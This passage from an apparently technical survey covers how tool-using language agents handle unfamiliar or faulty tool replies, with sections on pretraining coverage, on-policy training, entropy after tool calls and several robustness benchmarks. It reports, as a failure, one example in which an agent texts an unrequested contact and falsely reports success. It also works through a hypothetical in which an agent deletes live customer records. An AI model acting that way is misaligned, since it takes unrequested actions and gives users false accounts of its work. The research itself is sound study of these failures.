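Notes that the model writes and later reads back can contribute to either term. Suppose the agent saves a plan to a file and opens it twenty turns later. If the history still contains the save and the file system returns an exact copy, the environment adds nothing new, so any difference in the notes comes from the model's choices and counts toward the policy term. Notes from an earlier session are part of the hidden state, because the current history does not contain the actions that wrote them. If every training run began with an empty folder and the deployed agent begins with months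 of notes, the environment term is positive even though the model wrote the notes.

Messages from other copies of the model are observations for the agent that receives them, so a change in them counts towards its environment term. But this part of the environment depends on the model's own weights. If developers train an agent among copies of an older checkpoint and deploy it among copies of itself, the messages it receives change even though all the tools stay the same. Updating the copies during training would remove this part of the shift. This is an exception to the rule that the choice of training policy doesn't affect the environment term. An analyst who treats the whole group as a single system would count the same difference towards the policy term. Under either approach, unfamiliar outputs from the copies' own tools still count towards the environment term.

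When the user is simulated, the customer's opening message belongs to the task term and all later messages belong to the environment term. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents in which a language model usually plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and 31 language models play the same role. The agent was the same throughout, which rules out a policy term.

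The simulated customers were more cooperative than the human ones, gave more of their information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The people were crowd workers playing roles from written instructions, so customers with their own money at stake may differ from the simulators even more.

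A harness that truncates output changes the environment term if the training harness did not truncate output or truncated it at a different length. If both harnesses use the same limit, truncated text can still become more common because the policy term changes. For example, a student that prints whole files will often reach the limit, even if the demonstrator searched files for single lines and never reached it.

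The harness can also alter earlier parts of the history. In Kim and colleagues' notation, the tool environment returns a result and then rebuilds the history for the next turn. If the harness shortens old turns to save space, it may cut the model's own reasoning as well as tool replies. The update hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ) then no longer holds, and E must also cover the rewriting of the history. If the harness truncates a file without leaving a marker, the shortened file may look complete.

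### Identical text from different environments

The same tool output can require different answers, and sometimes the agent can tell from the history which is right. In one of Lv and colleagues' tests, a tool returns a discounted ticket price, and its description gives the discount, so the agent has enough information to work out the original price. The training rule halves prices and the test rule divides them by ten, so if the tool returns 18.8, the original price is 37.6 in training and 188 in the test.

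Other differences do not appear in the history. Suppose an agent deletes old tables from a database, and a test copy and the live system list the same tables and return the same confirmation. The environment term is then zero for every history the agent reaches, and a policy that depends only on the history must act identically in both. But in the live system the deletion destroys customers' records, so an environment term of zero does not guarantee safety.

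Suppose a deletion gains 1 unit in a test system and loses 100 in a live one, and let p be the probability that the system is live. Deleting yields 1 − 101p on average, so it beats doing nothing only if p is below about 1%. If the agent can first run a command that prints the server's name, which lowers its score by 0.1, and then delete only in a test system, checking beats deleting blindly once p exceeds 0.1%. In a training environment where every system is a test system, p is zero and checking only lowers the score, so on-policy reinforcement learning that counts this penalty would discourage it.

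The check also shows that the environment term depends on what the agent does. The two systems reply differently to that one command, so E and E′ are different rules. But an agent that never runs the command never reaches a history where the replies differ, so its environment term stays at zero.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that limited training can hide information from an agent even when the observation contains everything needed. After training on a few environments, many rules still fit what the agent has seen. They model deployment as a random draw from the possible environments, in which the agent isn't told which one it got, and call this model an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). If the distribution over possible environments is right, the agent's expected performance in this model equals its expected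 performance in deployment.

Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map works every time there, and training favours it. In a new zoo the map still shows where the otters are, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

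In an experiment on images of clothing, an agent had to keep guessing an image's label until it was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely. A variant that tried the remaining labels in turn performed equally well in training but better on new images. The trained agent saw only the image, whereas a language agent's context usually includes its failed attempts, so it at least has the information it needs to try something else.

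An agent can detect some hidden changes only after several tool replies. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents groups of tools that solve the same task, silently changed which group was reliable during a session, and compared the results with sessions where nothing changed. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choice. If a tool's failure rate rises from 5% to 50%, a single failure becomes ten times as likely, and three independent failures in a row become a thousand times as likely. Each error message may be familiar, so the agent can detect the change only by tracking how often the tool fails.

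## Whether pretraining already covers tool replies

A tool reply can be missing from agent training and still be familiar to the model. Before agent training begins, developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token across a huge collection of text. That collection probably holds a greater variety of error messages, log files and web pages than any training environment could return. This suggests an objection to treating unseen observations as a problem for agents:

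1. Pretraining included the kinds of text that tools return.
2. On-policy training leaves the model close to its starting point.
3. So a reply that agent training never produced is still familiar, and the agent will deal with it about as well as the starting model would.

Let π₀ be the starting model and π the agent after training. The conclusion follows only if π₀ acts well on histories h that contain the new reply and π(· | h) is close to π₀(· | h) on those histories.

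### Familiar text in an unfamiliar place

The claim that pretraining already covers tool replies is more plausible for single pieces of text than for whole histories. When someone posts a Python error report on a web forum, the next text is usually another person's advice. In an agent's history, the report follows the agent's own command, and the best continuation is often another command. Pretraining may have taught the model to read the report without making it likely to continue with a command.

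Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, tested how well purely pretrained models use a tool. Qwen2.5-7B solved 51.9% of the math problems in MATH500 when it answered in text alone, but only 18.0% when it could also run Python code and read the results. The 32-billion-parameter version's score fell less, from 43.1% to 37.0%, and on a harder competition set it rose from 4.2% to 7.1%. The smaller model's poor result may have little to do with the tool's replies, since it also had to write code in the required form. But after reinforcement learning with the tool, the smaller model solved 88.4%, so whatever it had learned about code and error messages in pretraining was not enough for competent tool use.

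How the harness formats tool replies also matters. Chat models use special tokens to mark the boundaries between turns, and these are unfamiliar to a base model. Xue and colleagues therefore left them out and introduced each result with the plain words "Code Execution Result:".

### How far on-policy training moves a model

The second premise has better support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They left out the penalty that developers often add to keep the model near its starting point. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and looked for the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and accuracy on six benchmarks of existing skills. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The SFT models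 lost accuracy on the benchmarks as they improved, most sharply when trained on mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a robot model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

A small example shows why sampling from the model might have this effect. Suppose the starting model gives four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first two are correct. Idealised reinforcement learning that rewards correctness raises the probabilities of the correct answers to 4/7 and 3/7, keeping their ratio the same. The trained model's divergence from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is then −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. If a demonstrator always gives the second answer, SFT moves all the probability there, and the divergence is −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the SFT model's divergence is more than three times as large.

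Shenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among all policies that always succeed. The proof covers only a single step with a finite set of outputs. It also requires the set of policies to meet a geometric condition that neural networks do not generally meet. The result therefore explains a tendency but does not guarantee the outcome for an agent.

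They also found that the divergence from the starting model, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over the new task's inputs, predicts how much a model forgets of the old tasks. In a toy image classifier, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, whereas the total change in the weights explained 34%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When they trained the toy classifier on SFT labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. Closeness to the starting model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

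Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on one of three target tasks, namely following instructions, answering multiple-choice questions and solving arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average drop on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter model. For the two larger models, the changes in percentage points were:

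| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
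| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop means the score improved. These GRPO runs included a penalty for diverging from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when the initial model wrote them all once. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because its data come from the current model, and that data from a nearly current model can be enough to get this benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues also credit on-policy sampling, but only because it keeps the divergence from the starting model small. In their tests, SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between gaining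 new skills and keeping old ones as reinforcement learning did.

The two papers differ on how well divergence predicts forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation was only 0.52. After SFT on its own answers to the multiple-choice questions, one Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After GRPO on arithmetic, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. These numbers are rough, because each estimate uses 100 examples and the tasks differ. Still, a small divergence on the training task does not ensure that the model's behavior on other tasks is unchanged.

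In a simulation with simple probability curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the target was far from anything the starting model produced. Agent training might meet this condition when it teaches long sequences of tool calls that the starting model would almost never attempt.

The evidence has two gaps for agents. First, neither study measured how models handle tool replies. Chen and colleagues used single prompts without tools, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained on tool use but scored only whether the model's calls matched reference calls. Second, both studies started from instruction-tuned models. If developers begin with SFT on recorded trajectories and then apply reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the SFT checkpoint and does not restore what SFT removed from the pretrained model.

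Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models before and after training, and checked whether paragraphs with similar internal representations stayed similar. On a scale where 1 means no change, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. The first model apparently still represented text unrelated to the new task much as it had before training. This supports the claim that on-policy training leaves reading ability intact, though an encyclopaedia paragraph on its own is an easier case than a strange reply in the middle of a task.

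### A stable average with a growing tail

Both papers measure closeness by average divergence, which can stay small even when the policy changes a lot at a few histories. If the divergence is 5 nats at 1% of histories and 0.001 nats at the rest, the average is about 0.05 nats.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), an engineering blog post, reports something similar in tool-using agents. It tracks the log-ratio between the probabilities that the trained policy and a reference policy give each token, using the 95th percentile of its absolute value. During training, this figure stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool calls. Meanwhile, the averages that developers usually monitor, including reward, loss, entropy and overall KL divergence, remained stable.

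The post's explanation is that reference probabilities are often low after a tool reply. Adding 0.019 to a probability of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.04, but adding it to a probability of 0.001 gives a ratio of 20. The variance of the training update depends on the square of this ratio, so a few low-probability tokens can dominate it.

Microsoft describes the experiments as small and short, designed to make the problem visible rather than to provide statistical power. They used one kind of setup with an unnamed open-weight model. Microsoft also reports similar trouble in long production runs but gives no figures. The tail stopped growing when the tools could return only a constrained range of outputs, which suggests that the replies themselves are a cause, not just their late position in a trajectory.

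Large ratios after tool calls are not necessarily a sign of damage, because an agent that learns to use tools should change most in what it does after a tool replies. But if training changes the policy most there, the second premise is weakest for the histories where the objection depends on it. The agent's response to a new reply could then be better or worse than the starting model's.

### What closeness to the starting model would preserve

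However, if the objection is right and the agent responds to an unseen reply as the starting model would, it could still read the reply but would lose what agent training added.

A starting model might ask for confirmation 20% of the time before deleting files. Agent training raises this rate to 95% after every warning in the training environment. A deployed tool then returns a warning in a form that training never produced. If the trained policy π equals the starting policy π₀ at that history, the rate is 20% again. The agent may understand the warning, name the right files and write a correct command, but still delete the files without asking.

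Training can also change the agent's behavior only to a limited extent if the agent must stay close to the starting model, even when the two needn't be identical. If the agent's divergence from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is at most 0.1 nats for this decision, it can't confirm in more than about 40% of cases. Confirming in 95% of cases requires a divergence of 1.34 nats.

Neither study of forgetting tests for this loss, because their benchmarks measure how much old skill a model keeps after new training rather than how far the new training generalizes. The safety tests in Chen and colleagues' study show whether earlier safety training holds up after later training on arithmetic, but they don't show whether it holds up when a tool returns an odd message. Falling back on pretraining could even help with task skill, if fine-tuning had made the model worse at recovering from tool errors.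 Only tests in agent settings can show whether the loss occurs for conduct.

A complete return to the starting model is also an extreme case. The instructions, tool descriptions and earlier replies that precede the strange warning may all resemble training, which could be enough to preserve the trained habit. How much of the habit carries over depends on what the model learned to associate it with, and KL divergence doesn't measure that.

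### Surprising replies and collapsing text

If pretraining fully covered tool replies, one might expect a pretrained model to assign them high probability. Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems over several turns with a Python interpreter, and plotted the model's probability for every token in one trajectory that went wrong. In the early turns, the interpreter's output contained tokens with extremely low probability. The model's own text was highly probable in the first turn, but stretches of improbable text appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense.

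They argue that the tool output lies outside what the model learned in pretraining, so the model becomes erratic after reading it, samples unlikely tokens and then has to continue from those too. Masking the output from the loss does not prevent this. They infer that the output is unfamiliar from the low token probabilities rather than from a search of the pretraining data.

Low probability can have other causes. For a given history and call, the model's average surprise at the reply is

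average of −log P(o | h, a) = H(E) + KL(E ‖ P)

where P is the model's prediction of the reply, E is the environment's actual distribution and H(E) is the entropy of E, meaning how unpredictable the reply is even to someone who knows that distribution. If a program prints a random six-digit number, the best possible prediction for it is one in a million, a surprise of 13.8 nats. No amount of pretraining could reduce that.

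The second term does measure the model's error, but the model may be failing to predict a particular result rather than struggling with an unfamiliar kind of text. The product of two long numbers has only one correct value, so H(E) is zero. A model that cannot do the multiplication will still assign the correct digits low probability, even though it has seen countless numbers. Agents call tools largely to get information they could not have predicted. To show that replies are unfamiliar, researchers would have to compare them with replies that are equally hard to predict but have a familiar form.

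The collapse that follows is stronger evidence than the surprise, though it comes from a single plotted trajectory. Xue and colleagues also compared training runs and found that training was smooth when the model could write only one response, but that gradients spiked and performance collapsed when it had several turns. Multi-turn runs also have longer histories and give the model more chances to make its own mistakes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the interpreter's output from the compounding errors that any long trajectory can have.

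Once unlikely tokens appear, the way they disrupt training is clearer. One factor in the size of the gradient for a sampled token c is

√(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model gives one token 0.99 and another 0.01, the factor is 0.014 when it samples the first and 1.40 when it samples the second, about a hundred times as much. A second factor is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. When an attempt earns less reward than others at the same problem, the usual clipping rule puts no upper limit on this ratio. A failed attempt full of unlikely tokens can therefore produce a very large update.

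The remedy was to drop any trajectory with a "void turn", in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Training became stable, and the model reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 22.1% for a model trained without tools. Filtering trajectories by their low-probability tokens did not stabilise training. The paper attributes this to thresholds that are hard to tune, but such tokens may also be more a symptom of failure than its cause.

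### Uncertainty after a reply

Other researchers have measured the model's uncertainty about its own next token instead of its surprise at the reply. The entropy of the next-token distribution,

H = −Σᵥ π(v | h) log π(v | h)

is zero if the model is certain and ln n if it considers n tokens equally likely.

In a pilot study for *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025), one agent used a search engine and another a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It also rose early in the initial reasoning, but not as high, so the uncertainty of starting a new passage doesn't fully explain the rise after tool calls. Search results raised entropy more than Python output did.

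Dong and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to a distributional shift between external text and the model's own reasoning. They say search has a larger effect than Python because search engines return richer text, while Python mostly returns numbers. But search would raise entropy more even if the model were familiar with both kinds of output, because a number often leaves one obvious next step, while a page of search results may offer three leads worth following. An agent equally likely to follow each lead has an entropy of 1.10 nats at that choice. This uncertainty is appropriate, since the agent hasn't checked any of the leads yet.

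Their training method makes use of this uncertainty. When entropy rises enough after a tool call, the system samples several continuations from that point so the model can learn which works best. They report better results than with standard methods, using half as many tool calls.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, found that entropy often falls. They took two models after SFT, had a language model judge each tool call as good or poor, and compared the average entropy of the reasoning before and after it. The changes, in thousandths, were:

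| Model | Judged quality of the call | Mathematics | Search | Deep search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Good | −37.3 | −14.5 | −23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Poor | +17.8 | +37.9 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Good | −41.0 | +1.4 | −30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poor | −1.0 | +33.0 | +2.1 |

Entropy fell after good calls in five of six cases and rose after poor ones in five of six. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because Li and colleagues averaged over whole passages of reasoning, while Dong and colleagues looked at the first few dozen tokens. If entropy in a 500-token passage is 0.5 higher in the first 50 tokens and 0.1 lower in the other 450, the average falls by 0.04, about the size of the larger changes in the table. The model's output would be less predictable before it chose how to proceed and more predictable afterward.

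The pattern fits the idea that only helpful replies settle a question. It doesn't show that the reply caused the change, since an easy problem could lead to both a good call and confident reasoning. Li and colleagues then rewarded tool calls that were followed by a fall in entropy. A Qwen model trained this way averaged 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 38.9% under ordinary GRPO and 37.9% under the branching method, which seeks out the points where entropy rises. For a Llama model, the corresponding figures were 39.0%, 36.4% and 37.4%.

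However, a model can be confident after a tool reply and still be wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a truncated file for a complete one may be very sure of its next step. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT with several harnesses on mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the final answer was right or wrong, and some long trajectories that ended in a wrong answer had low average entropy. The measurement covers only the most likely candidates for each token, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, so it leaves out any uncertainty spread over unlikely tokens. Even so, the results show that low entropy doesn't prove that a model has handled a reply correctly.

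In the same study, models with tools sometimes failed questions that they could answer without them. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B solved 8 to 13 with each harness that it had missed when answering directly, but failed 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt and the control loop along with the tools, so their results don't show that the tool replies alone caused the losses.

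### From training replies to deployed ones

These measurements suggest that the text after a tool reply is a delicate part of the trajectory, at least for the mostly small models researchers have studied in training. They are little help in estimating the size of an observation shift, because Xue and colleagues and Microsoft took their readings during training, when the replies came from the training environment itself. The environment term was zero by definition, but the improbable tokens and growing ratios still appeared. A reading of the same size in deployment would therefore not show that the deployed tools reply differently from those in training.

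Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute unstable training to the abrupt change in context that tool results bring. Their method gives extra weight to the most uncertain tokens after a tool call. It also discards any attempt that ends in a wrong answer and in which every tool call failed, because, they argue, the model can learn nothing reliable from it. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, gradients fluctuated less than under the void-turn filter, and accuracy was higher.

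But in those discarded attempts, the agent met a tool that never worked and handled it badly. The agent still encounters such failures while it samples, but no update lowers the probability of its bad responses to them. If a deployed service goes down for an hour, the agent faces a situation that occurred in its training environment but was excluded from its training loss. Filters of this kind make on-policy training more stable, but they also narrow the range of replies it teaches the model to handle, so the model depends more on pretraining to handle the rest.

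Researchers could test how well pretraining prepares an agent for unseen tool replies by saving histories from the training environment and replacing only the last reply with one the deployed tool would have returned. They would then compare the next actions of the starting model and the trained agent. If both chose well, pretraining would already cover that reply. If the agent read the reply correctly but dropped a habit it had learned in on-policy training, pretraining would have helped it understand the reply but not act on it as trained. Entropy and token probability can't distinguish these outcomes, because an agent can be equally confident in both.

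## How stronger models cope with faulty or noisy tool replies

Most agents with published training methods are small, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Stronger models might handle an unfamiliar tool reply better, because they know more or because their developers trained them in many more environments. But the developers of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't publish their training environments, so outsiders can't tell which replies are new to these models. Benchmarks of faulty tools instead measure how much worse a model performs with altered replies than with clean ones, whether or not its training included such altered replies.

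### Noise from users and noise from tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to existing tests of agents, including τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer service test, and VitaBench, which has interactive tasks in areas such as delivery. It uses kinds of noise that were common and harmful in logs of real conversations between users and agents. User noise includes vague or contradictory instructions and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing data, wrong facts and irrelevant padding.

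A language model inserts the noise by rewriting a user's message or a tool's reply during the task. The researchers repeatedly revised this model's instructions so that the noise would lower the performance of a reference agent, o3, as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. They then used the final instructions unchanged for every agent.

Across 25 model configurations, the average success rate on τ²-bench was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. On VitaBench, the rates were 41%, 33% and 32%. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They argue that a model can repair a garbled request from general knowledge but cannot infer what a failed tool would have returned. This would explain the 14-point gap between user and tool noise on τ²-bench, but the gap on VitaBench is only one point.

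Every model's success rate on τ²-bench fell when the tools were noisy. GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61%, losing about a quarter of its clean score, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 53% to 28%, losing nearly half. Qwen3-Max with thinking enabled had the highest clean score but also the largest drop in percentage points, from 87% to 56%. o3 had the smallest drop, from 70% to 57%, even though the researchers had tuned the noise against it.

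The paper also claims that reasoning ability does little to make models robust to noise, because thinking models treat noise as a meaningful signal and build elaborate arguments around it. Its scores support this only for search questions, where thinking models lost 22% of their noise-free score when tool noise was added and the other models lost 18%. Thinking models lost less than the others on τ²-bench (31% versus 38%) and VitaBench (20% versus 26%). The two groups contain partly different models, so these differences may not come from thinking itself.

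Failed calls did the most damage of any kind of tool noise. For most of the models tested, noise in the middle of a task hurt more than noise at the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but that midway it readily accepts a bad reply as fact.

### Tracing a failure to its first faulty stage

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, studied single tool calls and altered one stage at a time. They started from 48 tasks for 16 simple local tools and tested seven models. Fourteen kinds of alteration, each in a light, medium and heavy version, affect the tools' names and descriptions, the user's request, the content of the reply or the report of whether the call succeeded. Together with the clean runs, this gives 15,456 results. The average success rate was 97.9% without alterations. With them, the averages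 over the seven models were:

| What changes | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| The user's request | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Execution status, such as timeouts and partial results | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |
| Content of the tool reply | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |

The first two rows belong to the task term of the decomposition and the last two to the environment term. Changed content hurts most at every strength. The hardest kind, which removes evidence from the reply, lowered success to 14.2%.

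Some of that loss would affect any agent, because the missing information cannot be recovered. For missing evidence, a human annotator judged that the altered reply still allowed at least a partial answer in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy cases. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are not systematically unsolvable, but most of the heavy ones may well be unsolvable. The other three kinds of changed content still average about 56%, lower than any other group.

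The setup also makes recovery difficult because the model must give its final answer after a single tool reply. In deployment, an agent that receives an incomplete record can often query the tool again or try another source.

To find where a failure began, a program checks, in order, whether the model's output contains a call, whether the call's format is valid, whether it names the right tool, whether its arguments are complete and correct, and whether the final result is right. If an error could be a side effect of an earlier mistake, the program traces it back to the earliest stage that fits. For example, if a confusing name leads the model to choose the wrong tool and fill in arguments for it, the program records the choice of tool as the source of the failure, even though the arguments are wrong too.

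This tracing changed the diagnosis in 64% of failures after an altered execution status and in 35% after altered tool names, but in only 0.3% after altered content. Models that failed on altered content had therefore almost always misread the reply itself.

Zheng and colleagues checked the diagnoses in 98 failed cases and found that correcting the output at the identified stage would have rescued 71. It would not have rescued any of the cases involving execution status, because these require several further judgements, such as whether to retry. The diagnoses also helped to choose a remedy. Adding readable names next to altered tool names raised GPT-5.4-mini's success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. But the diagnostic program relies on information about which stage the researchers altered, so developers could not apply it directly to failures in deployment, where that information is unavailable.

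### Recovery over several calls

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks in which the agent can try again. By default, each call has a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five such faults per task. Some faults are visible, such as a timeout or server error, and prevent the call from taking effect. Others silently return missing, outdated or wrong data. In some tasks, one tool also stays blocked throughout, so the agent must find a way to work without it.

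The researchers tested seven open-weight models on ten sets of tasks, and faults lowered success rates in 69 of the 70 combinations. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped from 56.1% to 15.8%, while a 235-billion-parameter one dropped only from 57.9% to 42.1%. These models differ in more than size, so size alone may not explain the gap. Two other models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, each lost 20 to 21 points on telecom tasks, despite solving around 90% of them without faults.

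Visible faults harmed the small Qwen3 model more than silent ones. It succeeded in 6.2% of cases with server errors and 33.8% of cases with silent factual errors. In single calls, by contrast, changed content did more harm than a changed execution status. A likely reason for the difference is that a visible fault in a longer task leaves work undone that the agent must repeat, while a slightly wrong value may not affect the outcome.

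*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with five kinds of unreliable tools, on tasks that could all still be solved. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of them, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Agents did best when the tool returned the right value in an unfamiliar format, succeeding 58.1% of the time on average. That rate was 32.6% when calls failed during execution and 26.0% when the software between agent and tool dropped or changed the agent's arguments. Reformatting a reply therefore seems less harmful than withholding information. But each kind of fault was tested on different tasks, and there are no separate fault-free scores for each set, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were.

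Tian and colleagues also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with clean tools, and success rates were roughly 35 to 50 points higher than with faulty ones. After a failed attempt, giving the agent ten more rounds raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while briefly describing the problem with the tool raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. So in most cases the agents could recover but had not worked out what was wrong. Depending on the model, 44% to 76% of runs called the same tool again after a first error.

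*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) separates the effect of a tool reply from that of the agent's earlier mistakes more cleanly, because it gives every model the same correct conversation history. On average over ten models, irrelevant content in replies, such as sponsored search results, reduced the share of correct next calls from 59.8% to 47.0%. Promotional notices attached to a correct reply lowered that share by only 1.9 points. The paper reports the loss from irrelevant content as 27.3%, apparently dividing the 12.8-point drop by the lower score. As a share of the original 59.8%, the loss is 21%.

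A faulty reply can lead an agent to take an action the user didn't request, as well as fail the task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to text the last person who messaged them. The tool replies that it can currently retrieve only recent messages. A smaller request would have worked, but the agent instead opens the contact list, texts the first person on it and reports success.

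### Comparing losses from different changes

Three of these benchmarks allow a direct comparison because they also change the user's request or the tools' names and rules. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the stronger models. The single-call rows average results over all the medium-strength changes that Zheng and colleagues made. The last row, from the fixed-history tests in *Beyond Perfect APIs*, has two clean scores because the paper used different sets of tasks for altered replies and altered tool rules.

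| Test | Model | Clean | Tool replies changed | Request or tools changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 |
| τ²-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 57 | 65 |
| τ²-bench | o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 |
| VitaBench | GPT-5.2 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| VitaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
| VitaBench | o3 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Single calls | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 66 | 91 |
| Single calls | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 65 | 90 |
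| Fixed histories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 (replies), 71 (tools) | 72 | 63 |

Stronger models still lose accuracy when tool replies change. On τ²-bench and in single calls, this loss is clearly larger than the loss from other changes, as it was in AgentRobustBench. On VitaBench and with fixed histories, the two losses are about the same.

The comparison also assumes that the changes to requests and replies are equally severe, but there is no common unit for measuring the severity of a missing field and a vague request. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure to make both kinds of noise as harmful as possible, which is one way to match them. Zheng and colleagues assigned strength scores to their alterations and checked that heavy versions scored higher than medium ones within each kind, but this does not show that a medium change to a request is as severe as a medium change to a reply.

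### Sensitivity and prevalence

All these drops measure sensitivity, which is how much success falls when a given kind of fault occurs at a given rate. An agent's losses in deployment also depend on prevalence, which is how often such faults occur there. In the benchmarks, the experimenters choose the fault rate. Chen and colleagues state that their 40% setting is a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. Wang and colleagues based their noise on real logs, but they give no frequencies when describing those logs.

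None of the studies here reports how often tools fail or change their format in live use by agents, and there may be no public figure. The closest numbers come from benchmark runs without deliberate faults. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, errors were returned by 11.0% of terminal commands, 5.2% of calls to a database of US company filings, and 0.3% of file operations.

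Many such errors are the agent's own fault. The terminal commands in the banking test ran code that the models had written. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) attributes 59.5% of failed file calls to missing files, paths or other resources. An agent can cause this kind of failure by guessing a file's name. *StateMirror* (2026) found that 43.9% of 4,398 coding runs had at least one hallucinated tool call, meaning a call based on a false assumption about the environment. An error rate from logs therefore mixes the agent's mistakes with faults in the tools. It also misses silent faults, such as files truncated without a marker.

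Ordinary errors may also do less harm than the injected ones. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the API of ServiceNow, a business software platform, and met errors at similar rates in the tasks it completed and the ones it failed. The paper concludes that the agent usually recovers from a failed call and that unreliable tools do not explain its failures.

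Existing logs of real use don't fill the gap. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed 153 sessions from workshops in which data curators used the coding agent Claude Code. The sessions contain 5,816 tool calls, but the analysis classifies the agent's failures rather than the tools'. *AgentLens* (2026) documents a naturally occurring fault. It traces malformed tool arguments from the model Kimi K2.6 to a bug in the tool parser of OpenRouter, a service that connects applications to models. In 15 of 21 reviews, the agent had resent nearly the same call even after error messages named the missing fields. The case shows that such faults occur in practice and that an agent can handle them badly, but not how common they are.

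Without a measured rate, one can only assume one. If each additional percentage point of faulty calls costs s points of success, then

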